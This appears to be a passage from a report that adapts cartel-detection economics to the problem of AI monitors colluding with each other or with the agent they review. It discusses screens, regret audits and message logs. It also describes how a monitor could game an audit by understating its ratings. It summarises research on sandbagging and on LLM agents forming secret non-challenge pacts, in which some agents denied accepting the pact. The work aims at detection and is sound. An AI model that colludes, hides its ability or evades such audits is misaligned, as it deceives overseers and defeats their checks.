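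These cartels were unusually easy to study because every bidder in the cartel periods colluded and the dates were well established. An operator would need examples of both colluding and honest pairs to train a similar screen for monitors. It could instruct some monitors to collude, as in the deviation probes, but it would struggle to find pairs it could confidently label as honest.

### Why a screen cannot prove a case

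In an earlier draft of *Detecting Cartels*, Harrington (2004) divides the economic work on a cartel into three stages. Screening identifies markets that deserve a closer look. Verification means trying to rule out competition as an explanation by accounting for costs, demand and anything else that affects prices. Prosecution means convincing a court. He compares screening to how tax authorities use statistical models to choose which returns to examine, without treating a suspicious return as proof of fraud.

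Pachnou and Westrik (2022), in *Data screening tools in competition investigations*, report that authorities usually rely on screens to start an investigation or to decide which cases to pursue first. Statistical evidence rarely wins a case in court, but it can help plaintiffs reach discovery, when they gain access to a firm's private documents. Chassang and Ortner cite the Nasdaq lawsuit, which built on Christie and Schultz's analysis, as a successful example. In 2007, the US Supreme Court made reaching discovery harder by ruling in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that parallel conduct alone isn't enough.

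A screen also flags many innocent parties if collusion is rare. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 pairs of monitors colludes, and that a screen flags 90% of colluding pairs and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 pairs, the expected results are:

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged pairs, about 8%, collude. The other 999 are honest, even though the screen flags only 1% of honest pairs.

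Chassang and Ortner express the same calculation in odds, the probability that a party is guilty divided by the probability that it is innocent:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of guilty flagged / share of innocent flagged)

= (1/999) × (0.90/0.01) ≈ 0.09

By one estimate, US courts require odds of roughly 1 to 1 in ordinary civil cases, 2 to 1 where the standard is "clear and convincing" evidence, and 10 to 1 in criminal cases. A flag from this screen falls far short of even the lowest standard.

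The screen would still be useful. An operator with 1,000 pairs would have about 11 to investigate, each about 80 times as likely to collude as a pair chosen at random. Running the deviation probes on all 1,000 pairs would be too much work, but the operator could run them on those 11.

*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2023) shows that combining several screens can reduce false positives. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a pair that failed both would have odds of collusion of 0.09 × 90, or about 8, which is a probability of 89%. But if shared blind spots can trigger both screens, the second would flag the same honest pairs and add little. The operator should choose a second test that relies on different evidence, such as a partner swap.

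The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption, and collusion between monitors may not be spread thinly over many pairs. Firms in different industries decide separately whether to form a cartel, but if a tendency to collude comes from a model's training, an operator that runs 1,000 pairs on that model might have 1,000 colluding pairs or none. The operator should therefore check the total number of flags before it looks at individual pairs. About 10 flags would be normal if all the pairs were honest, while several hundred would suggest a problem with the model or the screen.

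### Finding a baseline for monitors

Any screen needs a baseline for behavior without collusion. Economists can often estimate a competitive price, but no theory predicts how often two honest monitors should miss the same violation, so an operator has to estimate that rate from known cases, such as planted violations.

The closest precedent is a test of independence that Bajari and Ye applied to bids for highway maintenance in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota. As Harrington explains, competing firms' bids can rise and fall together because the same things affect their costs. Bajari and Ye therefore first predicted each firm's bid from public information, such as an engineer's estimate of the project's cost, the firm's distance from the site and how busy it was. They then checked whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids were correlated, which they shouldn't be if the firms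 are competing.

Of 23 pairs of firms that had bid against each other often enough to test, four failed at the 5% significance level, whereas about one would be expected to fail by chance if all were honest. Three of the four pairs met only two or three times a year, so colluding was probably not worth the trouble. That left one suspicious pair, and a related test of whether firms responded to costs in the same way flagged another. The firm in both pairs had received a prison sentence for bid rigging some years earlier, and both of its suspected partners had paid damages for colluding with it.

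An operator can adapt this test by checking whether A and B miss the same violations more often than the difficulty of detecting them would explain.

### Testing joint misses

Suppose the operator tests A and B on 1,000 known violations, and each misses 100, or 10%. If their misses are independent, the expected number that both miss is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10

The operator finds that both monitors missed 40. To judge whether this could be chance, it needs the standard deviation. For n violations, of which A misses a and B misses b, this is:

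SD = √[a × b × (n − a) × (n − b) / (n² × (n − 1))]

= √[100 × 100 × 900 × 900 / (1,000² × 999)] ≈ 2.8

The operator has found 30 more joint misses than expected, an excess of over ten standard deviations. Chance can't plausibly explain this, but the excess alone doesn't show that A and B collude.

But the calculation assumes that all violations are equally hard to spot. Suppose that 800 of them are easy and each monitor misses 2.5% of those, while the other 200 are hard and each monitor misses 40%. Each monitor still misses 20 + 80 = 100 violations in total. The expected number of joint misses without any coordination is now:

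800 × 0.025 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.5 + 32 = 32.5

The unexplained excess shrinks from 30 to 7.5. Applying the same formula to each group and combining the results gives a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the excess is now about two standard deviations. That would justify looking further, but it is no longer striking.

Difficulty has this effect because both monitors' misses cluster on the same items. If the two monitors find each item equally hard, the general rule is:

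expected share of joint misses = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across items

In this example, the average miss rate contributes 0.01 and the variance 0.0225, for a total of 0.0325. Most of the expected joint misses therefore come from differences in difficulty.

Even the remaining excess may not be due to collusion. Suppose the hard group contains 100 violations that each monitor misses 20% of the time and 100 that each misses 60% of the time. The average miss rate is still 40%, but the expected number of joint misses among hard violations rises to 4 + 36 = 40. Adding the 0.5 from the easy group gives 40.5, slightly more than the operator observed, so differences in difficulty within the hard group could account for all of the remaining excess.

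An operator could explain away almost any number of joint misses by dividing the violations finely enough by difficulty. It should measure difficulty with several monitors unconnected to A or B, and sort the violations before it looks at A's and B's verdicts. It must not use A's and B's own misses to measure difficulty, because two monitors that agreed to ignore certain violations would make those violations look hard.

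A better baseline would also allow for the blind spots that similar models share. The operator could run other pairs on the same 1,000 violations, including pairs that have as much training in common as A and B but can't coordinate. The simplest such pair is a separate copy of each monitor, run without a shared log or any sign that another monitor exists. If the isolated copies also both miss about 40 violations, contact between A and B isn't the cause. If they both miss about 33, the gap is small enough that the operator should repeat the test with new violations.

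The isolated copies can't rule out every kind of collusion. If both monitors cover for the agent even without contact, their copies will too, and will both miss violations just as often. The unconnected monitors might also share this sympathy for the agent, in which case the operator would be comparing colluding monitors with other colluding monitors. Huber and Imhof's methods had a similar problem, becoming less accurate when trained on mislabelled tenders. To reduce this risk, people can rate the difficulty of a sample of violations by hand.

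The test also needs a lot of data. An operator that plants 20 violations a week, as in the earlier example, will need 50 weeks to reach 1,000 and may have replaced one of the monitors by then. The result would be much less certain with a smaller set. With 100 violations in the same proportions, about 3 joint misses would be expected from difficulty alone, and the same degree of excess would raise this to only 4.

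An operator can sometimes learn more from limited data by testing for a break at a known date, such as the day it gave A and B a shared log. Harrington warns that the date must come from outside the data. If the operator searches a year of results for the week with the largest jump and then tests whether that jump is significant, it will find false breaks, because the largest jump in 52 weeks will usually look unusual. A break on the right date can also have another cause, such as an update to one of the models that day.

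### When firms adopt the same pricing algorithm

The hotel lawsuits raise a different screening problem. Competing firms may buy the same pricing software because it works well, or because each knows that the others will use it to keep prices high. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes telling these motives apart by checking whether adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt.

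The test depends on how a software developer makes money. In Harrington's model, the software has the legitimate benefit of adjusting prices to changes in demand that firms can't track themselves. A firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it.

If firms decide independently whether to adopt the software, the developer has no reason to make it charge more on average. Higher prices would raise adopters' profits, because their rivals would also charge more, but they would raise a non-adopter's profit even more, because it could undercut everyone else. Firms would then have less reason to buy the software, so the developer keeps the average price at the competitive level however many firms adopt it.

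If firms agree to adopt together or not at all, none of them can stay out and undercut the others. The developer then earns the most by maximising the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer outsiders remain to take their customers, and the group's most profitable price rises.

Simple numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 300 − 2 × its own price + the average price of its rivals, where 300 is the average level of demand. Harrington's formulas then give these average prices:

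| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters, if coordinated | Non-adopters, if adopters coordinate | All firms, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 107 | 101 | 100 |
| 50% | 117 | 102 | 100 |
| 75% | 131 | 106 | 100 |
| 100% | 150 | – | 100 |

When adopters coordinate, non-adopters also raise their prices a little because they face less competition. Harrington prefers to test the adopters' prices, since non-adopters may take time to react. He also advises against simply comparing adopters' prices with non-adopters'. If firms with low costs are more likely to adopt, adopters might charge less than non-adopters even when they collude.

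To apply the test, an economist collects adopters' prices from several markets or periods with different adoption rates and estimates:

adopters' price = β₀ + β₁ × adoption rate + effects of other factors

A β₁ clearly above zero suggests coordination. Harrington cites the German petrol station study described earlier as a proof of concept. He expects the test to work even if only some adopters have an agreement, but it can't show which ones.

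The estimate can mislead if firms that adopt early differ from those that adopt late. If high-cost firms adopt first, for example, adopters' average price will start high and may fall as lower-cost firms join, which could hide an agreement. The test works better if the timing of adoption is unrelated to prices, for example because the developer had too few staff to install the software everywhere at once.

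The prediction for independent adopters also assumes that the developer deliberately chooses the most profitable design. Programs that learn prices by trial and error, like those of Calvano and colleagues, might settle on higher prices as more firms adopted them, even if the firms had not coordinated their adoption. A positive β₁ would then be a sign of harm to buyers but not evidence of an agreement. Harrington presents the test as one piece of economic evidence to use with others, or as a screen for choosing cases to investigate.

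### When one model fills several roles

The obvious equivalent for monitors is to check whether miss rates rise as one model fills more roles. Suppose an operator runs many projects, each with an agent and two monitors. Model X is always monitor A. In some projects it is also monitor B, and in others it fills all three roles. If a larger share of violations gets past both monitors as X fills more roles, the pattern resembles adopters' prices rising with the adoption rate.

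A rising line wouldn't mean the same thing for monitors as it does in Harrington's test, where independent adoption predicts a flat line. With monitors, innocent causes already predict a rising one. When X is both monitors, they share blind spots, so more violations get past both even if each monitor's own miss rate stays the same. When X is also the agent, it may write faults that it can't recognise as a reviewer, and it may favour its own work. The operator also has no developer's profits from which to work out how steep the line should be without collusion.

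The operator can learn more from the comparison by using the same planted violations in every project, submitting them under the name of that project's agent, and recording only monitor A's verdicts. A's blind spots don't depend on who fills the other roles, so if A misses 10% of these violations when X fills one role, it should still miss about 10% when X fills all three. A rise to 19% would mean that A responds to the identity of the other systems, which shared blind spots can't explain.

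A rise would still not prove collusion, because the innocent explanations for a partner-swap result, such as a division of labour between the monitors, apply here too. The operator would also have to make sure that A's input contained enough to identify the model in the other roles, such as names, a shared log or coding style, because otherwise A's behaviour couldn't depend on which model it was.

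An operator can assign X to roles at random, which gives it an important advantage over an economist. An antitrust authority can't choose at random which petrol stations install new software. Without random assignment, an operator might give X more roles on projects where X performs best, and the low miss rates on those projects could hide collusion.

A flat line wouldn't clear X either. Harrington notes that his test fails when every firm belongs to the cartel but only some use the software, because average prices are then high at every adoption rate and β₁ is zero. Model X could produce the same result if it covers for any AI system it works with, as the models in the peer-preservation experiments did for peers. Its miss rate would then be high in every project, however many roles it filled, so the operator would have to compare that rate with X's miss rate when it has nobody to protect.

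## Auditing one party's own decisions

Deviation probes and outcome screens both look for a connection between two parties. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) instead proposes auditing one seller at a time, without looking for an agreement between sellers. Each seller must show from its own records that it could not have earned much more by changing its prices. A cartel member normally can't show this, because it could have earned more at the time by undercutting the others.

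A seller can pass this audit whatever its rivals do. It can also pass if its prices move with theirs for a good reason, as when all the hotels in a business district charge more during the week. Because the records come from normal trading, behaving well only when it detects an inspection does not help software pass.

### Calibrated regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have earned with different prices if its rivals had still charged what they did. To find the calibrated regret, an auditor takes each price the seller used and looks for the one replacement that would have been most profitable across all the rounds with that price:

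calibrated regret = maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(pₜ), xₜ) − u(pₜ, xₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds and pₜ is the seller's price in round t. The demand function xₜ gives the amount the seller would have sold at each price in that round, and u(p, x) = (p − c) × x(p) is its profit if each unit costs c. The rule σ assigns a replacement to every price, such as replacing 1.70 with 1.65. Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as T grows.

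Suppose a petrol station pays €1.40 a litre for fuel. On weekdays it charges €1.70, sells 1,000 litres a day and earns €300. At €1.65 it would have sold 1,400 litres and earned €350, which is €50 more. At weekends it charges €1.80, and no other price would have earned more. Its calibrated regret is (5 × 50 + 2 × 0) / 7, or about €36 a day.

The calculation excludes retaliation by design. A station that keeps its price high to avoid a price war may be maximising its long-run profit, but it still has regret and fails the audit.

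### The records and the test

The auditor can't observe how much the station would have sold at €1.65 on a day when it charged €1.70. The seller's software therefore has to choose its prices partly at random and, in each round, log the probability it gave to each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. Suppose it charges €1.65 on a random 10% of days and sells 1,400 litres on each of them. The auditor counts 14,000 litres (1,400 ÷ 0.1) for each of those days and zero for all the others, which gives the correct average of 1,400.

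The test then has four steps:

1. Estimate the seller's calibrated regret for every cost in a range that the auditor considers plausible.
2. Keep the lowest of these estimates.
3. Add a margin of error, which is larger if the software rarely tried some of the prices.
4. Pass the seller if the total is no more than twice the target level of regret.

The second step gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs. The third puts the burden of proof on the seller, because even an honest seller will fail if its record has too little variation.

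This was too strict for many honest sellers, whose software never tries certain prices at all. A shop might always charge 2.99 and never 3.00, for example. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, therefore test pessimistic calibrated regret, which is the highest calibrated regret that fits the seller's records:

pessimistic regret = maximum calibrated regret over all demand functions that match the records

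If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the nearest lower price it did try, since customers don't buy more when a price rises. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought.

Both versions need a great deal of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is:

T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

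Here k is the number of possible prices, r is the target regret, π is the smallest probability the software gives to any price it uses, and α is the accepted chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, a π of 1% and an α of 5%, the formula gives nearly 7 billion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, but Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

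### How an opponent can steer a seller

Many pricing programs meet a weaker standard called best-in-hindsight regret, which compares a seller's total profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller with private information can collude and still meet this standard. In their example, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. They collude by charging 0.66, except that the first seller can recognise customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned the first seller more, because it would have had to charge both groups the same. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret captures this missed profit.

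The 2025 paper shows that the weaker standard fails even without private information, because an opponent can steer a seller into high prices. Two sellers can each charge 1, 2 or 3, and under competition both charge 2. One seller is a learner that adds up what each price would have earned so far and nearly always picks the leader. Its profits per round are:

| Learner's price | If the opponent charges 1 | If the opponent charges 3 |
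|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1.230 |
| 3 | Just under 0.385 | 1.155 |

Suppose the opponent charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for another 1,100. During the first phase, the learner charges 1, and 3 is a very close second in total earnings. Soon after the opponent switches, 3 has the highest total. A price of 2 would now earn the most per round, but its total is about 85 behind that of 3 and catches up by only 0.075 a round. Closing the gap would take more than 1,130 rounds, and the game ends before then.

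The learner earns about 1,656 in total, compared with 1,617 under competition, and the opponent also earns more. Neither could have done better with a single fixed price, so both meet the weaker standard, but both fail on calibrated regret. The learner would have earned 0.075 more per round by charging 2 whenever it charged 3, and the opponent would have earned more in the first phase by charging 2 instead of 1.

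An opponent can also manipulate a seller that minimises calibrated regret, but then the opponent's own regret stays high, so the opponent fails the audit. If both sellers have almost no calibrated regret, they can't be keeping prices above the competitive level.

### Costs that look higher than they are

This guarantee depends on knowing the sellers' costs. If the petrol station's cost were €1.55 instead of €1.40, it would earn €150 on a weekday at €1.70 and only €140 at €1.65, so its high price would be the right one. An auditor that considers €1.55 plausible has to let the station pass.

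Hartline and colleagues found that this can happen without anyone lying. They simulated two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and gave each its true cost. In most runs, the programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At the first program's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, which would fail a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003, so the program passes if the auditor's range of plausible costs includes 0.3.

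The researchers suggest that a regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the market and narrow the range. Pricing software suppliers could also have to log the costs their customers enter.

### Auditing a monitor's verdicts

No published study appears to have applied this audit to AI monitors, so the adaptation here is this report's own analysis, and its figures are invented. Monitor A would have to show that its verdicts made good use of the information it had, much as a firm would have to show that its prices made good use of market conditions.

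Suppose the operator loses 100 for each missed violation and 1 for each escalation (a flag that staff then check). If A rates a change as 5% likely to be a violation, approving it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 and escalating it has a loss of 1, so the expected regret of approving it is 5 − 1 = 4. A should escalate any change it rates as more than 1% likely to be a violation.

In the following week of 1,000 changes, A misses 6 of the 40 violations:

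| A's rating | Changes | Violations | Verdict | Cost | Cost of the opposite verdict | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 800 | 2 | Approve | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 5% | 80 | 4 | Approve | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| About 28% | 120 | 34 | Flag | 120 | 3,400 | 0 |

A's losses total 720. Flagging everything would have led to a loss of 1,000 and approving everything to a loss of 4,000, so A has no best-in-hindsight regret. A monitor could therefore hide favours to its partner behind good work on other changes. Calibrated regret exposes the 80 changes in the middle row, with a regret of 4 each.

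The audit finds regret only because the operator recorded A's ratings. A seller with useful information reveals it by charging different prices, but a monitor can only approve or flag. Without the ratings, the operator would see that the 880 approvals produced a total loss of 600 and that flagging them all would have produced a loss of 880, so it would find no regret.

Once A gives ratings, the operator no longer needs A's verdicts. A script can escalate every change rated above 1%, so A cannot approve a change it has rated at 5%. A can still manipulate only its ratings.

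### What the operator has to supply

A seller aims to maximise profit, so all its decisions can be measured on that scale, but a monitor's verdicts have no common scale until the operator sets a payoff for each one. The result of the audit depends heavily on these payoffs. If the penalty for a missed violation were 10 instead of 100, approving a change rated 5% would be correct. The operator may need different penalties for a disabled security log and a minor breach of the style rules.

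Whether A should escalate a change also depends on how busy the staff are. Suppose they have time to check only 20 changes a week, and the 20 most suspicious are each 30% likely to be violations. Checking one of these saves 30 on average. If A escalated a change rated 5%, it would displace one of them and save only 5 on average. Approving it would then be the better choice, and the regret of 4 would disappear.

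With two monitors, the operator also has to decide who is responsible when both approve a violation. If it gives A and B a penalty of 50 each, each has reason to approve changes rated up to 2%, although the operator would want to check anything above 1%.

A seller also learns how much it sold, whereas a violation that A approves may never come to light. The operator has to find out what A missed by planting violations or having staff read a random sample of approvals. If each approval has a known chance of being read, the operator can weight the results as the pricing audit weights sales figures. But violations are rare among approvals. A weekly random sample of 20 of the 880 approved changes would include one of the 6 missed violations only about once every seven weeks. The operator also cannot assume the worst about unread changes, as the refined pricing audit does for untried prices, because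 no monitor could pass if every unread change were counted as a violation.

Hartline and colleagues see no legitimate reason for a seller to use a pricing algorithm that performs badly, since sellers want to make money and have many good algorithms to choose from. But an honest monitor may have high regret because it was poorly trained or because nobody told it how bad a missed violation is. The operator should therefore state the payoffs in A's instructions and treat a failed audit as a reason to improve or replace A, not as proof of collusion.

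### Hidden ability

The pricing audit's weakness gets worse here. A can pass by giving all 880 approved changes a rating of 0.7%. Six of them are violations (0.68%), so the rating is accurate on average, and approving changes with that rating is correct. A looks to the operator like an honest monitor that can't tell the 80 riskier changes from the other 800.

When the test is applied to a monitor, the hidden quantity is the monitor's ability instead of a seller's cost. A monitor passes if it understates its suspicion or pretends to lack the skill to form one. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for sellers, which can pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. But an auditor can at least compare a seller's claimed costs with invoices and the costs of similar firms, whereas there is no equivalent of an invoice for checking what a monitor can recognise.

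The audit still limits how many violations A can approve. When the operator knows which changes were violations, A can pass only if they make up at most 1% of its approvals. With 40 violations among 1,000 changes, A could approve at most 9 of them and still pass. A monitor that missed more would fail whether it was colluding or incompetent.

To tighten this limit, the operator needs evidence of what A could have caught. One option is to compare A with an unconnected monitor, C. Suppose C gives 80 of the changes that A approved a 5% chance of being violations, and later checks confirm that about 5% of them are. The operator can then calculate A's regret as if A had known what C knew, which restores the regret of 4 for each of these changes. This shows that the information was enough to raise suspicion, but not that A had the skill to use it. C also sets only a minimum standard, since A may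 be able to catch violations that C misses.

The operator can also count every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this when it tests its models for dangerous skills, to get "a conservative upper bound on performance", according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*. If A declined to rate a change or said that it couldn't tell, the operator could assume that A had recognised any violation in it. This would stop A from concealing a violation by refusing to answer, but A could still give a falsely low rating.

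### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging and mostly study it in tests of dangerous skills, where a model might hide what it can do to avoid restrictions. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform, so it is more useful for judging whether auditors could detect sandbagging than for estimating how often it happens.

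The most thorough test so far is by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tasks. A second team had to find those two. It could question the models, read their answers, examine their activations and compare them with a weaker model it knew to be honest. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named one of the sandbagging models as the only one that should be deployed.

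These results suggest that comparison models are less helpful than they seem. A sandbagging model was hard to tell apart from a genuinely weaker one that performed similarly. Comparisons can also make honest models look guilty. The small comparison model won or drew 97% of its noughts and crosses games against a perfect player, better than some much larger models. An operator that expected A to match every smaller monitor at catching every kind of violation would sometimes wrongly accuse A.

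Retraining worked better. A single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back, and the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, not detecting it. An operator could follow this advice by training every monitor, whether or not it is suspected of collusion, on a few correctly judged violations before using it.

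The method may not work on every model. Taylor and colleagues warn that their two sandbagging models, which came from the same original model, may have been unusually easy to restore. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform could resist a different method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it correct answers. Their result supports the earlier warning not to clear A just because retraining brings no improvement.

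Other researchers look for hidden ability inside the model. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three small models they had set up to sandbag. They restored a model's full ability by resetting one part of its internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. An operator would probably need examples of A answering honestly to do the same, and the operator may not know which of A's answers are honest.

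The pattern of a model's answers may also reveal sandbagging. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small model told to do badly on a multiple-choice test chose option E or F 58% of the time. An auditor can look for such a pattern without estimating the model's true ability. But a more capable model could imitate a normal pattern, and a monitor that only approves or flags produces few patterns to check.

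AI developers also search their models' test transcripts for signs of sandbagging. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the company had another of its models grade 1,000 Claude Mythos Preview transcripts from 0 to 10. Anthropic made a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company thinks a sandbagging model would probably reveal its intentions in its written reasoning at least some of the time, but doubts that this will remain true. An operator that used the method on A would also face its original problem of relying on another AI system to report A's misconduct.

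*Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether a model is willing to underperform, without knowing its true ability. The model takes a harmless data-analysis test but is told that the test measures a dangerous skill. Further training on invented documents then makes this claim more believable. If the model's score falls as a result, the drop shows that it is willing to underperform.

An operator could adapt this by showing A the same planted violations with and without a note that the company will retire the agent if its work fails review. If A catches 90% without the note and 70% with it, it probably could have caught most of the violations it missed with the note. As with the two-name probe, the violations have to be clear, and a monitor that underperforms in both conditions will show no gap. The test would also miss a monitor that covered for its partner for a reason the operator hadn't thought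 to test.

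## Communication audits, from messages to model internals

Deviation probes, outcome screens and decision audits all infer collusion from prices or verdicts. Cartel investigators usually want more direct evidence, such as an email that proposes a price, the minutes of a meeting between competitors, or a public announcement that makes sense only as a signal to a rival. An operator of AI monitors has much better access to this kind of evidence, because it can log the messages the monitors exchange and, if it runs the models itself, record the numbers they compute while they write.

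### Why courts want evidence of communication

US courts define an agreement as a state of mind, using phrases such as "meeting of minds". Firms could in principle reach that state without communicating, but plaintiffs rarely win unless they can show that the firms did communicate. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, attributes this to the difficulty of recognising collusion from prices.

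Economists define collusion by a strategy of reward and punishment. That strategy exists only in the firms' managers' heads, and an outsider sees only the prices it produces. If two petrol stations keep raising their prices one after the other, they may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have risen for both.

Harrington argues that convicting firms on such evidence alone would do harm in two ways. Honest firms would change their behavior to avoid looking guilty. For example, two competitors whose costs had fallen might stagger their price cuts. Firms would also be less deterred from forming cartels, because they have less reason to stay innocent if courts often convict innocent firms. Messages reduce wrongful convictions because they show why managers chose their prices.

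Communication is still only evidence of collusion, since firms can communicate without colluding. Harrington gives the example of two firms that promise each other they will raise prices, but only one does. They never had a shared understanding, even though they communicated openly.

Companies can also communicate without words. In US auctions of radio spectrum between 1994 and 1998, some bidders used the last three digits of a bid to refer to a different licence. Choosing those digits cost a bidder at most $999, while winning bids exceeded $2 million. The Department of Justice alleged that Omnipoint used them to offer rivals a deal not to bid against each other for certain licences. When a rival undercut an airline in the late 1980s, the airline sometimes retaliated with low fares at the rival's hub and put the letters "FU" in front of them in the reservation system.

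The digits and letters were suspicious because they had no other commercial purpose. An operator's audit should similarly cover everything one monitor can write and the other can read, including severity ratings, labels and file names.

### Examining a strategy directly

Harrington thinks the case for requiring communication is much weaker when software sets the prices, because the strategy is in the code rather than hidden in a manager's head. He proposes that the law ban certain kinds of pricing algorithm. Investigators could then prove a violation without emails, by reading the code or by feeding data into the program and watching the prices it sets. He leaves open whether this would work in practice.

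An operator already uses the second method when it shows monitor A the same violation under two names. For the first method, the closest substitute is an activation probe, since nobody can read a language model's weights like code. The probe works only if a monitor's decision to collude leaves a pattern in the activations and the probe responds to that pattern rather than to something correlated with it.

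Messages are easier to study, so they are a good place to test how much the operator's extra access is worth.

### Talk and action

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared what AI agents wrote to each other with what they then did. Their agents shared a task, such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings or transferring patients between hospitals. They discussed it for several rounds, and then each chose its actions. The researchers measured whether a pair of agents had gained at the others' expense:

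coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

As in the pricing audit, an agent's regret is how much more it could have gained by choosing better, given what the others did. If each agent in the pair has a regret of 0.1 and each of the others has a regret of 0.3, the pair's advantage is 0.2. To measure collusion in the messages, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read them and give a score from 0 to 5.

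They then gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They tested 19 models:

| | Models whose advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
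| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, and that their messages mostly don't reveal it. The counts in the first row only weakly support this. If the channel made no difference, about half of the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The two columns also use different standards, because any rise in advantage counts but the message score has to rise by a full point. The private channel also gave the pair more room to coordinate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

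One example shows how hard it can be to judge such messages. An agent told its partner it was claiming a poster task because the task suited its skills, and suggested the partner take something else to avoid duplicating work. The message may have given the pair an advantage, but it also reads like good teamwork.

Advantage and message score were nearly unrelated across the 19 models, with a correlation of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. An auditor who ranked the models by how collusive their messages looked would have learned almost nothing about which pairs gained at the others' expense.

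In the opposite mismatch, some agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose actions that weren't collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They suggest that such agents may have coordinated badly or had no good way to carry out the plan. An operator that finds a message in which A offers to approve anything B approves should therefore check A's verdicts before concluding that A did so.

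### A secret channel in a card game

Talk and action matched much better in an experiment from *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026). The agents played Liar's Bar, a card game in which four players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that the cards match a target. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. The researchers offered a player a secret channel to a partner of its choice, which opened only if the partner agreed.

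In games among four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), players with a secret channel challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% without one. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. They gained by cooperating over the channel, where 80% of their 1,869 messages revealed a player's cards and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

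A challenge in this game resembles a monitor's flag, since both subject a false claim to a check. The pact not to challenge is therefore the closest parallel in these studies to two AI systems agreeing to approve each other's work. But the players gained points from the pact, and a monitor may have nothing comparable to gain. The models were also much smaller than those an operator would probably use.

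Zeng and Rudzicz tested more models on the offer alone. The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players, yet ten of twelve models accepted it at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When they described the channel neutrally, Claude accepted every time and Qwen accepted 58% of the time. Newer models also changed their answers with the wording, and some denied having accepted when only their public report was visible.

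To learn whether its monitors would use a private channel, an operator should therefore describe the channel neutrally and log what they do instead of asking them afterwards. No published study appears to have done this with monitors, but one could be modeled on these two experiments. The operator would give A and B a private channel in some weeks and a public one of the same capacity in others, and plant the same kinds of violation throughout. If both monitors missed more violations only when the channel was private, secrecy would be a more likely cause than the chance to talk. The operator might then be able to tell from the messages whether the monitors had made a pact or only divided the work.

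### What a message log can miss

Coordination may need no messages. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues coordinated even though they could not communicate, and two copies of one model may both cover for an agent because each would have done so alone. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined 229 episodes in which AI agents colluded without being told to. The agents put their coordination into words in only two of them.

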